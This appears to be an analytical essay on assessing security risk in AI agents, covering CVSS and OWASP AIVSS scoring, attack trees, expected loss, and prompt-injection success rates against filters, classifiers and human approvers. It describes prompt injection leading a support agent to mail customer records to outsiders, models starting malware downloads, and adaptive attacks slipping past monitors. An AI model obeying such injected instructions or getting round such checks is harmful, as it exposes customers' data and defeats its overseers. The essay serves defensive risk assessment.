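Suppose the company restricts its support agent so that it can write only to the customer whose record is open. The company also has a marketing agent that can email anyone but has no access to customer records and reads only text from staff. Both agents pass the two tests. The company then lets the support agent hand tasks to the marketing agent. A stranger's email could now make the support agent pass customer records to the marketing agent, which could email them to anyone.

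*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that checking components one by one can't rule this out. The smallest example has three capabilities, *u*, *v* and a forbidden *f*, and one rule, that anything with both *u* and *v* can reach *f*. An agent with only *u* and an agent with only *v* are each safe alone, but together they can reach *f*.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, measured how often such combinations occur among skills, the add-on packages that give an agent new abilities. They defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Of 1,520 skills from a public registry, 651 individually contained none of these combinations. An automatic scan flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills. The scan was deliberately overinclusive, so the researchers audited a sample of 200 flagged combinations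 and estimated that 18.2% of the flags were real risks. Under a further assumption, about 4% of all pairs, or 8,600, would be real risks.

A dangerous pair does not always lead to an attack. The researchers tested some pairs that would let a model download and run a program, as malware often does. When they asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 started the attack in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 stopped after the download and Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control experiment, compliance was highest with no skills installed. Permissions therefore limit what an attacker can do through an agent, but they don't predict whether a given model will do it.

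A supporter of the two tests can reply that the company should apply them to everything that shares a session or exchanges messages, not to each agent separately. Wang and colleagues recommend checking combinations whenever somebody installs a skill. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the three properties they have, so that software can block an action or ask for approval. Adding one harmless-looking tool may then mean removing another or requiring a person's approval.

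### Several agents that all fail

Suppose the company also has a newsletter agent that reads web pages, holds a list of fifty subscribers and can email anyone. Like the support agent, it has all three elements. The tests don't rank agents that have all three, so they can't show the company which to repair first, whether it has two such agents or twenty.

Meta presents its rule as a supplement to ordinary security principles, not as a way to rank agents, but the blast-radius maps can rank some of them. If the support agent's credentials reach everything the newsletter agent's do and more, taking over the support agent is at least as damaging. The company should start there unless that agent is much harder to attack or to repair. Often, though, each agent can reach something the other can't. One might be able to leak fifty addresses and another to delete a week's orders, and a list of permissions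 doesn't show which is worse.

Two agents can also have the same reach but differ in how easily an attacker can use it. Constantin reports that Manifold Security found a way for other browser extensions to make Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw's severity as high under the default settings, but critical if the user had turned on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently.

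## What do severity scores say about a flaw in an agent?

A team that cannot separate two findings by their permissions will often turn to a severity score, usually CVSS. FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports incident response teams, owns and manages CVSS. OWASP has since built AIVSS, which adds points to a CVSS score for the features that make a system an agent. Finding B scores higher than finding A on both, but the gap is much smaller on AIVSS. The smaller gap matters much more to a company with thirty findings than to one with two.

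### What the base score measures

An assessor scores a flaw in CVSS 4.0 by answering eleven questions. Five concern the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, whether it depends on particular conditions in the target, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether someone else has to do something, such as open a file. The other six concern damage. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists them as the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated High, Low or None, once for the "vulnerable system" and once for "subsequent systems". A calculator converts the answers into a score, which is Low from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium up to 6.9, High up to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0.

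The vulnerable system is the one with the flaw, and a subsequent system is anything downstream that the flaw harms. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification counts human safety as part of the subsequent system. Version 3.1 covered downstream harm with a single yes-or-no metric called Scope, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* lists as retired.

The separation suits agents because a flaw in the support agent does most of its harm outside the agent's own software. But an assessor still has to decide where the vulnerable system ends. If the agent and the customer database count as one system, finding B has a high confidentiality impact on that system and perhaps none beyond it. If the database counts as a separate system, most of the impact is counted downstream. OWASP advises assessors to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach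 through its tools and other agents, so they could get most of the answer from the blast-radius map.

OWASP does not always follow this advice in its own examples. In one, malware feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the supply. OWASP records no impact on any subsequent system, although the residents seem to fall under "human safety".

### Why FIRST separates severity from risk

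FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the base score should not be used alone to assess risk, because it leaves out the threat and the deployment. By design, the calculation also assumes the worst where an assessor has not described the threat or the environment. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* calls the result "system-agnostic, worst-case severity".

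Two optional groups of metrics adjust the base score. Threat metrics describe how far exploitation has progressed, and Environmental metrics describe the deployment. The label shows which groups went into a score: CVSS-B for the base alone, CVSS-BT or CVSS-BE with one group added, and CVSS-BTE with both. With the Environmental metrics, the support company and the shop whose agent knows only the opening hours could score the same flaw differently.

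A full CVSS-BTE score would still leave out most of what the company needs for its decision. If we assume base scores of 2.1 for finding A and 8.7 for finding B, B's score is about four times A's, but the loss from B is 400 times the loss from A. A scale that stops at 10 can't show a ratio like that, and FIRST doesn't claim that it can. Its guidance for version 3.1 told teams to weigh monetary losses and the threat of injury separately.

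### How far do assessors agree?

A score is useful for ranking only if two competent people would give the same flaw roughly the same number. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this on 196 people who used CVSS at work (*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, 2023). Each person used CVSS version 3.1 to score four of eight flaws from short written descriptions.

Interviews and a trial survey with experienced assessors had identified three metrics as troublesome, and participants did not answer consistently on any of them. They agreed least on Scope. For each of the five flaws on which the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants chose one value and 40% the other, and the agreement coefficient stayed below 0.1, where 1 is full agreement.

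Participants also disagreed on much simpler questions. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker plants code in a web page, and the code runs when somebody visits. In the official examples, the visit counts as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had originally assessed, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating. In total, 51 of the 118 repeat assessments landed in a different severity band. Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the documentation during an assessment did better, but about 30% of the sample had never read it.

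The study probably overstates the disagreement on an average metric, because the researchers looked for difficult metrics and because real assessors know more about a flaw than a short description can include. For agents, though, the choice of metrics may understate disagreement. The researchers excluded the impact metrics because they depend so much on context, and the impact of a flaw in an agent depends almost entirely on context. Participants in the main survey complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, compared with 3 to 9 times for each of the metrics studied.

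Version 4.0 removed Scope, and the study can't show whether the replacement works better. An OWASP example suggests that some of the problems remain. In it, an attacker slowly shifts an assistant's goal over many conversations. OWASP marks user interaction as "Active" because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but the metric covers only whether a person *other than the attacker* has to take part. Correcting this would probably raise the base score above the 2.1 that OWASP gives.

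Finding A resembles a "banner disclosure", a flaw that participants found especially awkward to score. In a banner disclosure, a web server reveals its version number, which harms nobody but may help an attacker choose the next step. NVD scores the study's example 5.3. Most participants also rated it Medium, but 9.2% gave it no severity at all, and some argued that it was not a vulnerability. Another participant admitted choosing "physical access" as the attack vector just to lower the score. Scores for a leaked system prompt with no secrets in it could reasonably vary as much, so the 2.1 assumed here for finding A is one of several defensible scores.

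Despite all this, most participants found CVSS useful and wanted to keep using it, largely as a standard way to communicate a flaw's severity. Only 55% used either of the optional adjustments at work, while 59% used CVSS to set priorities. Many organisations therefore seem to rank repairs by the base score alone, which FIRST says they should not do.

### How AIVSS adjusts the score for agents

Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, calls scoring agents and language models one of the hardest problems in vulnerability management and says existing methods were not built for it. OWASP has tried to fill this gap with the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and it seems to be the current version.

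An assessor begins with a CVSS 4.0 score, then rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. All details of the support agent below are invented, including its ratings, which apply OWASP's criteria.

| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | Support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It commits actions in production without a person's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | It has broad, powerful tools, such as databases or cloud accounts | 1.0 |
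| Language | Ordinary language directly drives its planning and tool use | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Its behaviour varies widely and has weak guards | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1.0 |
| Persistence | It keeps long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It takes on different roles while running | 0.5 |
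| Multi-agent | It works within a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | It can alter its own tools or control flow, or run code it has written | 0 |
| **Factor_Sum** | | **7.0** |

The next step calculates an uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor_Sum ÷ 10) × ThM

The term 10 − CVSS is how far the flaw's base score is from the top of the scale. The ten factors determine how much of that distance the uplift covers. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has published a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical.

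OWASP gives two reasons for setting the default at 0.97, so close to 1. Attacks on agents are often written in ordinary language, which needs no compiling or adapting. Attackers also increasingly use AI to turn a published description into a working attack, which shortens the time between disclosure and use.

The last step adds the uplift and allows for controls:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × Mitigation_Factor

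The mitigation factor is 1.0 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that have been validated and can be enforced consistently. The default is 1.0 because OWASP finds that controls on agents are frequently incomplete, untested or easy to bypass. The minimum is 0.67 because OWASP judges that agents are too unpredictable for any control to remove all of the added risk. OWASP calls this minimum a provisional figure agreed on by its contributors, and plans to revise it as organisations report how well their controls work. It gives no separate reason for 0.83, which is roughly halfway between the other two values.

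### The two findings under AIVSS

The assumed base scores, 2.1 and 8.7, match two of OWASP's worked examples, in which an assistant's goal slowly shifts and an agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session. OWASP has not scored the support agent. The figures below come from applying OWASP's formula, with the default threat multiplier, to the details invented for the company.

| | Finding A | Finding B | Gap |
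|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS (assumed) | 2.1 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| Uplift | 5.4 | 0.9 | |
| AIVSS with no control | 7.5 | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| AIVSS with a partial control | 6.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| AIVSS with a strong control | 5.0 | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Finding B still ranks first, but finding A has risen from Low to High, and the gap between their scores has shrunk by about two-thirds. If the company counts its existing filter as a partial control, finding A scores 6.2 today and finding B scores 9.6, which is a sensible order.

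Oddly, finding A gains 5.4 points in the uplift column and finding B gains only 0.9, though both are in the same agent. Much of the uplift comes from the agent's autonomy and powerful tools, which B exploits and A barely uses. The formula gives A more points only because A started with a lower score.

The threat multiplier has a similar imbalance because it applies only to the uplift. If finding B moved from a published exploit to active use by criminals, its rounded score would stay at 9.6. A company that wants its priorities to reflect real attacks would need another source, such as EPSS, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published flaw.

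### Why the gap shrinks

Some rearrangement of the formula, which OWASP does not publish, shows what is happening. Write *k* for Factor_Sum ÷ 10 × ThM. Without a mitigation factor, the score is then:

CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × *k* = CVSS × (1 − *k*) + 10*k*

For the support agent, *k* is 0.7 × 0.97, or 0.679, so every finding scores 0.321 × CVSS + 6.79. Findings with the same *k* keep their order, but the differences between them shrink to less than a third of their original size. All the scores move towards 10, and the lowest move furthest. A flaw that does no damage, with a CVSS score of zero, would score 6.8.

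This leaves few flaws in the lower bands. On the support agent, an uncontrolled flaw with a CVSS score from 0.5 to 6.7 is rated High, and one with a score of 6.8 or above is rated Critical. A company that set repair deadlines by band would give nearly every flaw one of the same two deadlines.

One advantage of the compression is that it also shrinks disagreements between assessors. If one person scored finding A at zero and another at 5.3, as people did with the banner disclosure, their AIVSS scores would be 6.8 and 8.5. But the formula reduces real differences in the same proportion as errors.

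The effect is weaker on a simpler agent. With a Factor_Sum of 3, the two findings would score 4.4 and 9.1. The order can also change when teams compare flaws across agents. Finding A, at 7.5 on the support agent, would rank above a flaw on the simpler agent with a CVSS score of 6.3 and an AIVSS score of 7.4. OWASP intends this kind of reordering and tells teams to follow the AIVSS ranking rather than the CVSS one. The reordering makes sense here only if autonomy and powerful tools make a leaked prompt much worse, and they mostly don't when the prompt contains no secrets.

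An assessor can avoid part of the problem by rating the factors separately for each finding. OWASP's instructions are ambiguous on this, because the rating criteria describe the agent as a whole, but the worked examples set a factor to zero when it is irrelevant to the attack. In the example of the shifted goal, the Tools factor is 0 because the scenario involves no outside tools. If the company counted only autonomy, language, non-determinism and opacity for finding A, the Factor_Sum would be 4 and the score 5.2, which is much easier to defend than 7.5. Two careful teams could therefore score the same flaw more than two points apart only because they read the instructions differently.

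### What a strong control does to the ranking

Suppose the company restricts who can receive the agent's email and tests the restriction well enough to call it strong. Finding B's score then drops from 9.6 to 6.4, which is Medium. Without a filter, Finding A would score 7.5 and rank above B.

On this agent, every finding without a control ranks above every finding with a strong one, regardless of their severity. A strong control multiplies the score by 0.67, so a finding with one can score at most 6.7, while a finding without a control scores at least 6.8 with the same factor ratings. The MAESTRO formula also raises the ranking of uncontrolled exposures, but here they always rank above strongly controlled ones if the agent has a Factor_Sum of 7 or more at the default threat multiplier.

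This is defensible as a rough rule, since a good control may leave very little risk. But by the company's figures, finding A without a filter could cost at most $5,000 a year, even if someone were certain to extract the prompt. Finding B would cost $2,000,000, so its probability would have to fall below 0.25% a year for its expected loss to be smaller than finding A's. The probability through email text alone is now 30%. Even an impressive control that cut this to 1.5% would leave an expected loss of $30,000 a year from that route. A single factor of 0.67 cannot distinguish that control from one that stops almost every attack.

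### OWASP's ten examples

OWASP scores one example for each of its ten core agentic risks, all with the default threat multiplier and no control. These scores show the same compression. The last column gives the change in band.

| Example | CVSS | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.9 | Critical, unchanged |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 9.7 | High to Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 9.4 | High to Critical |
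| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 10.0 | Critical, unchanged |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 9.3 | High to Critical |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 8.9 | Medium to High |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 9.2 | Medium to Critical |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 9.7 | Critical, unchanged |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 8.3 | Medium to High |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 7.1 | Low to High |

Three examples are rated Critical before the uplift and seven after it. The CVSS scores span 7.3 points and four bands, while the AIVSS scores span 2.9 points and two bands.

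OWASP advises users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so that a 9.4 and a 9.7 get the same priority. The advice is sound, because the factor ratings are far too coarse to support a difference of 0.3. But a team that followed it would have seven equal first priorities and three equal second ones, whereas CVSS gave it four groups.

Amplification changes the order of only one pair among OWASP's ten examples, although OWASP says it can "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings. Cascading failures start at 7.1, below identity impersonation at 7.4, and finish a tenth of a point above it. Since both finish in the Critical band, OWASP's rule is to ignore the difference.

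OWASP forbids averaging AIVSS scores because they are not interval data, meaning that the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. But the AIVSS formula itself subtracts a CVSS score from 10 and multiplies the remainder, which makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. Wunder and colleagues cite a related 2018 critique of CVSS by Jonathan Spring and others, who found no empirical or theoretical justification for its base score formula. Any flaw in the CVSS score carries over into AIVSS, which then applies a second formula whose constants OWASP has not yet calibrated. OWASP is also preparing a companion method based on SSVC, which uses decision trees instead of a numerical score.

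### The case for raising low scores

AIVSS raises low scores for a good reason. It argues that in ordinary software, the application's permissions put a fixed ceiling on the damage from a flaw. An agent can plan, combine tools and carry information between systems, so a small flaw may do much more damage. AIVSS compares a SQL injection in a passive reporting tool with the same flaw in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. Giving both the same score would ignore the extra damage the agent could do.

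The poisoned-memory example is more persuasive than the arithmetic. An insider plants false material in the database that a company's public-relations agent consults, and the agent then leaks internal information. Each answer may do only limited damage, but the false material persists across sessions and the agent acts on it without anyone checking, so a base score of 5.8 does seem too low.

CVSS 4.0 can already represent some of this through its ratings for subsequent systems and its Environmental metrics, which creates a risk of double counting. An assessor who follows OWASP's advice will raise the base score because the support agent's tools reach other systems, then add more points because the Tools factor is 1.0. But CVSS has no metric for long-term memory or the absence of human approval, and AIVSS at least makes the assessor consider them.

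OWASP's most practical suggestion is to use the scores to choose a repair. If the uplift is large compared with the base score, OWASP says, most of the risk comes from the agent's surroundings, so the team should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory rather than concentrate on the technical flaw. This agrees with the earlier argument for starting with permissions.

If the company followed the test, however, it would restrict the support agent's tools in response to the wrong finding. Finding A, the leaked system prompt, has the large uplift. Finding B has an uplift of only 0.9 on a base of 8.7, which would suggest an ordinary technical flaw, but it comes from the agent's permissions, not from a bug.

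The scores also reflect repairs poorly. If the company restricts the mail tool and lowers the Tools factor from 1.0 to 0.5, finding B drops from 9.6 to 9.5, while finding A, which the restriction hardly affects, drops from 7.5 to 7.1. The company could instead record the same restriction as a strong control, which would lower B to 6.4, or as a lower impact in the CVSS score. This choice would change the result far more than most of the repairs the company might be comparing.

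OWASP tells assessors to read the individual factor ratings alongside the final score, and the ratings are more useful for choosing a repair. The support agent is rated 1.0 for both Autonomy and Tools, which points the company to the missing approval step and the unrestricted mail tool. This is true for either of the two findings.

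## How much does a control help while other routes stay open?

Unlike CVSS and AIVSS scores, an estimate in money can show how much harm a repair would prevent, provided the team also works out what an attacker could still do after the repair.

The expected loss from finding A, the leaked system prompt, is 0.6 × $5,000, or $3,000 a year. No repair of finding A, whether a better filter or a complete redesign, can save more than that, because at best it reduces the loss to zero.

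The ceiling is useful because it doesn't depend on how well the repair works. If one engineer thinks the better filter would stop 99% of the remaining leaks and another thinks 50%, their estimates of the savings differ by less than $1,500 a year. For finding B, the theft of customer records, each percentage point of probability is worth $20,000, so lowering the chance of theft by only 0.15 points would save as much as the best possible repair of finding A.

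The rule is only as accurate as the loss estimates it uses. If the leaked prompt also helped an attacker steal records, finding A's ceiling would have to include part of the loss from finding B. A control that addresses several findings also has a higher ceiling.

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) object in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* that an average can hide rare but extremely costly failures. A 0.6 chance of losing $5,000 and a 0.0015 chance of losing $2,000,000 both have an expected loss of $3,000, but only the second might bankrupt a small company. Such a company could reasonably pay more than $3,000 to remove the second risk, much as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim. For very large harms, then, the ceiling limits the average saving but not what a company should be willing to spend. Finding A is too small for this difference to matter.

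### Attack trees

Finding B has two attack routes, so its expected loss depends on how they combine. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised a diagram of such routes, with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. Nagaraja and Bahsi later used this kind of diagram for their healthcare assistant.

Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, used the example of a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open or arrange for someone to install it badly. These are alternatives, so they sit under an OR node. To overhear the combination, the attacker has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the numbers aloud, so these steps sit under an AND node. If each step has a price, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

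In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. The owner pays that person more, which raises the bribe to $80,000. But the attacker can instead hire thugs to threaten the person for $60,000, so the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000 and a third of the extra protection against bribery is wasted.

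The team can also assign probabilities to the branches of the same tree. If the branches are independent, the team calculates the chance of completing an AND node by multiplying the chances of completing each step. For an OR node, it multiplies the chances that each branch fails and subtracts the result from 1.

In finding B, the attacker wants to send customer records to an outside address. Hidden instructions have to reach the model, the model has to follow them, the software has to look up the records, and the mail tool has to send them. The first step has an OR node under it because the instructions can arrive in the text of an email or in an attachment. The company's estimate of 0.30 for each route covers the whole sequence, from the arrival of the message to the theft.

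### Closing one route

With both routes open, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and the expected loss is $1,020,000. If the company closes the attachment route completely, the chance falls to 0.30 and the expected loss to $600,000. Closing the email route as well removes the remaining $600,000.

The first repair therefore saves $420,000 and the second saves $600,000, even though the two routes are equally dangerous. The first saves less because in 9% of years attacks through both routes would have succeeded, so closing only one would not have prevented the loss. A team that values each repair separately, with the other route still open, would estimate that the pair saves $840,000, when together they save $1,020,000.

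The company proposed a different repair, which restricts who can receive the agent's email. Suppose this cuts the chance of success on each route from 0.30 to 0.03. The chance stays above zero because an attacker can become a customer. The chance of a theft is then 1 − 0.97², or 0.0591, and the expected loss is $118,200. The restriction closes neither route, but it reduces the expected loss by $901,800, more than twice as much as closing one of them, because both routes depend on the agent sending email.

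A control can also reduce the loss from a theft rather than its probability. If a limit on lookups kept the loss to $100,000, the expected loss would be $51,000 with both routes open. The limit would have to apply to the whole year's lookups, though, or an attacker could come back for the rest.

### What if attackers change routes?

These figures assume that the two routes succeed or fail independently and that closing one does not affect the other. Either assumption could be wrong. The table shows how the expected loss changes under three assumptions about the routes.

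| | Both routes open | One route closed | Saved by closing one | Both open, recipients restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The routes are independent | $1,020,000 | $600,000 | $420,000 | $118,200 |
| One attacker takes the best open route | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| The routes never both succeed in the same year | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |

In the second row, a single attacker chooses one of two routes, each with a 0.30 chance of success. If the company closes one route, the attacker uses the other, so the company saves nothing until it closes both. The order of repairs matters when the routes have different chances of success. If the attachment route had only a 0.10 chance, closing the email route first would save $400,000, while closing the attachment route first would save nothing.

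Several attackers can switch routes too. If everyone who would have used attachments moved to email text and succeeded as often there, the chance of a theft would stay at 0.51. The $420,000 saving assumes that no attacker switches in response to the control.

Attacks through the two routes are also likely to succeed or fail together, since both depend on whether the same model follows hidden instructions. A model update could raise or lower the risk on both routes at once. In the extreme case, where either both attacks succeed or neither does, the figures match the second row. Closing one route is therefore probably worth less than $420,000, and possibly far less. The recipient restriction removes about 90% of the expected loss in every row.

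A chance of 0.03 on each route could mean that the restriction is always on but occasionally lets a clever attack through. It could also mean that the restriction works perfectly in nine years out of ten and somebody switches it off by mistake in the tenth. In the second case, the expected loss would be a tenth of $1,020,000, or $102,000, slightly less than before. But the company would have no protection on either route in the tenth year, so it should check regularly that the restriction is still on.

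### How long does a filter last against repeated attempts?

An attacker who fails can send another email with little effort. If a filter misses a share *m* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it misses at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. A filter that stops 95% of attacks therefore has a 51% chance of missing at least one in 14 attempts and a 92% chance of missing at least one in 50, so an attacker could get past it in an afternoon.

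Some published tests report success rates for both a single attempt and a series of attempts, which makes it possible to check the independence assumption. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives later results, including some for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 from its system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

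| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

Repetition helps attackers a great deal, but less than the formula predicts, probably because success rates vary widely between situations. Opus 4.6, for example, resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. If an attack always worked in 5% of situations and never in the other 95%, the average success rate would be 5% after one attempt and still 5% after a thousand. This shouldn't reassure an individual company much, because it doesn't know which kind of situation its own agent is in.

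### Attackers who learn from failure

The formula can also err in the other direction, because a real attacker may improve between attempts. Many published tests use a fixed set of attacks that worked on older models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) criticises this practice. It reports breaking 12 well-known defences, fully or substantially, using human attackers and automated methods that adapt to the defence.

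*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one, using a small open model. Averaged over the defences, the success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked best against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so ranking products by their scores against fixed attacks may be badly wrong.

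Filters on an agent's commands have a similar weakness. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) reports that Adversa AI surveyed eleven tools and found that attackers could bypass the command filters of ten.

The newest commercial models are much more resistant than these results might suggest. On the Gray Swan benchmark in July 2026, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the best model from another developer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, describes results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it reports.

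A cheaper model may not offer the same protection. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It was weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a graphical interface. A company that moved its support agent to a cheaper model would need to re-estimate the 0.30.

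The test with no successes in 720 attempts consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times by a firm that Anthropic had commissioned. By a common statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. That gives 0.4% for 720 trials, but ten runs of one scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios gives 4%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) also states that the firm optimised its attacks against an older model. The result therefore shows little about an attacker who studies the current one.

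Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that one such attacker, the researcher Johann Rehberger, then did much better against the same product, succeeding in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts. The two results are compatible because the test estimated how often a prepared set of attacks works, while Rehberger looked for an attack that would work. A company with valuable records should give more weight to his result, though a small sample can't establish the exact rate.

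Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) discusses a challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack one assistant failed. Willison similarly accepts that developers' training of their models has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against running a system where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

### Checks outside the model

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a check in the application code held. It inspected each reply before the user saw it, and no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

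This is encouraging for finding A, where the company's filter also looks for known text in the agent's replies. It is less informative about finding B, because the filter inspected only one channel and the support agent can also send data out through its mail tool.

The recipient restriction is a deterministic control on an action, and there is less evidence on how well such controls withstand a determined attacker. In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* still treated it as an open question whether they would hold against strong adaptive attacks or fail as earlier defences had. There is good reason to expect the restriction to work, because no wording in an email can add an address to an approved list that the model cannot edit. But the assumed fall from 0.30 to 0.03 is a guess until somebody tests the restriction by attacking it.

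### How much does an approval step add?

The company could instead ask an employee to approve every outgoing email. In Anthropic's coding product, users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they can be critical when they have something substantial to read.

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is better evidence. The testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

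Suppose the support staff did as well as the testers, and each route saw one serious attempt a year. At 13.6%, approval would lower the expected loss from $1,020,000 to about $900,000, and at 5% to about $980,000. The staff would also have to keep approval switched on. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions in its coding product start in a mode that skips all permission requests.

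Anthropic's automatic approval system, which uses a classifier to block dangerous actions, also has limits. It missed 12% of attacks by an outside firm, Apollo Research, and still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Those attacks were deliberately difficult, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be very different.

### The case for partial controls

A control that fails against a patient expert can still be worth having. Schneier advises teams to consider who the attackers are and what they can afford. If a safe holds $100,000, its owner needs to worry only about attacks that cost less than that. An attacker may also gain much less than the victim loses. Stolen records might sell for $20,000 even if the theft costs the company $2,000,000. If a control raised the cost of the cheapest attack from $5,000 to $25,000, a criminal who wanted a profit would have no reason to try, although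 one with a grudge might. The control has to raise the cost of every route, because the criminal will use any that stays cheap.

Many attackers are careless. They copy a known attack, send it to thousands of addresses and move on when it fails. Tests that use a fixed set of attacks are a reasonable guide to how well a filter will work against these attackers, even if such tests overstate its strength against others.

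Partial controls also give defenders more time to detect an attacker. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of attempts, and that the company notices one in five of the blocked attempts and shuts the attacker out. Each attempt then has a 0.05 chance of succeeding and a 0.19 chance of exposing the attacker. The chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.19), or about 0.21, even if the attacker is willing to keep trying indefinitely. Without detection, such an attacker would almost certainly succeed. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly counts an attack on defences that raise an alarm as successful only if the harmful action happens before the first alarm.

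Detection helps only if the response stops the attacker. Blocking one email address will not stop an attacker who can get another for free, but switching off the agent's access to records during the investigation would.

### When do layers multiply?

Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.25% if their failures were independent. An attacker with 50 attempts would then get through at least once with probability 0.12, compared with 0.92 against one filter. But if both filters use the same model and miss the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.92. Measuring how often the second filter stops attacks that the first missed shows how much protection it adds.

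Anthropic's figures allow this calculation for the classifier and the testers. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers had stopped six of those 116, or 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. Putting the testers behind the classifier would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the two had failed independently, the share would have reached 90.5%. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch as well.

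Measured gains from added safeguards vary widely. VentureBeat reported that safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. For Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of attempts differ, but a team should not assume that a reduction measured in one setting will hold in another.

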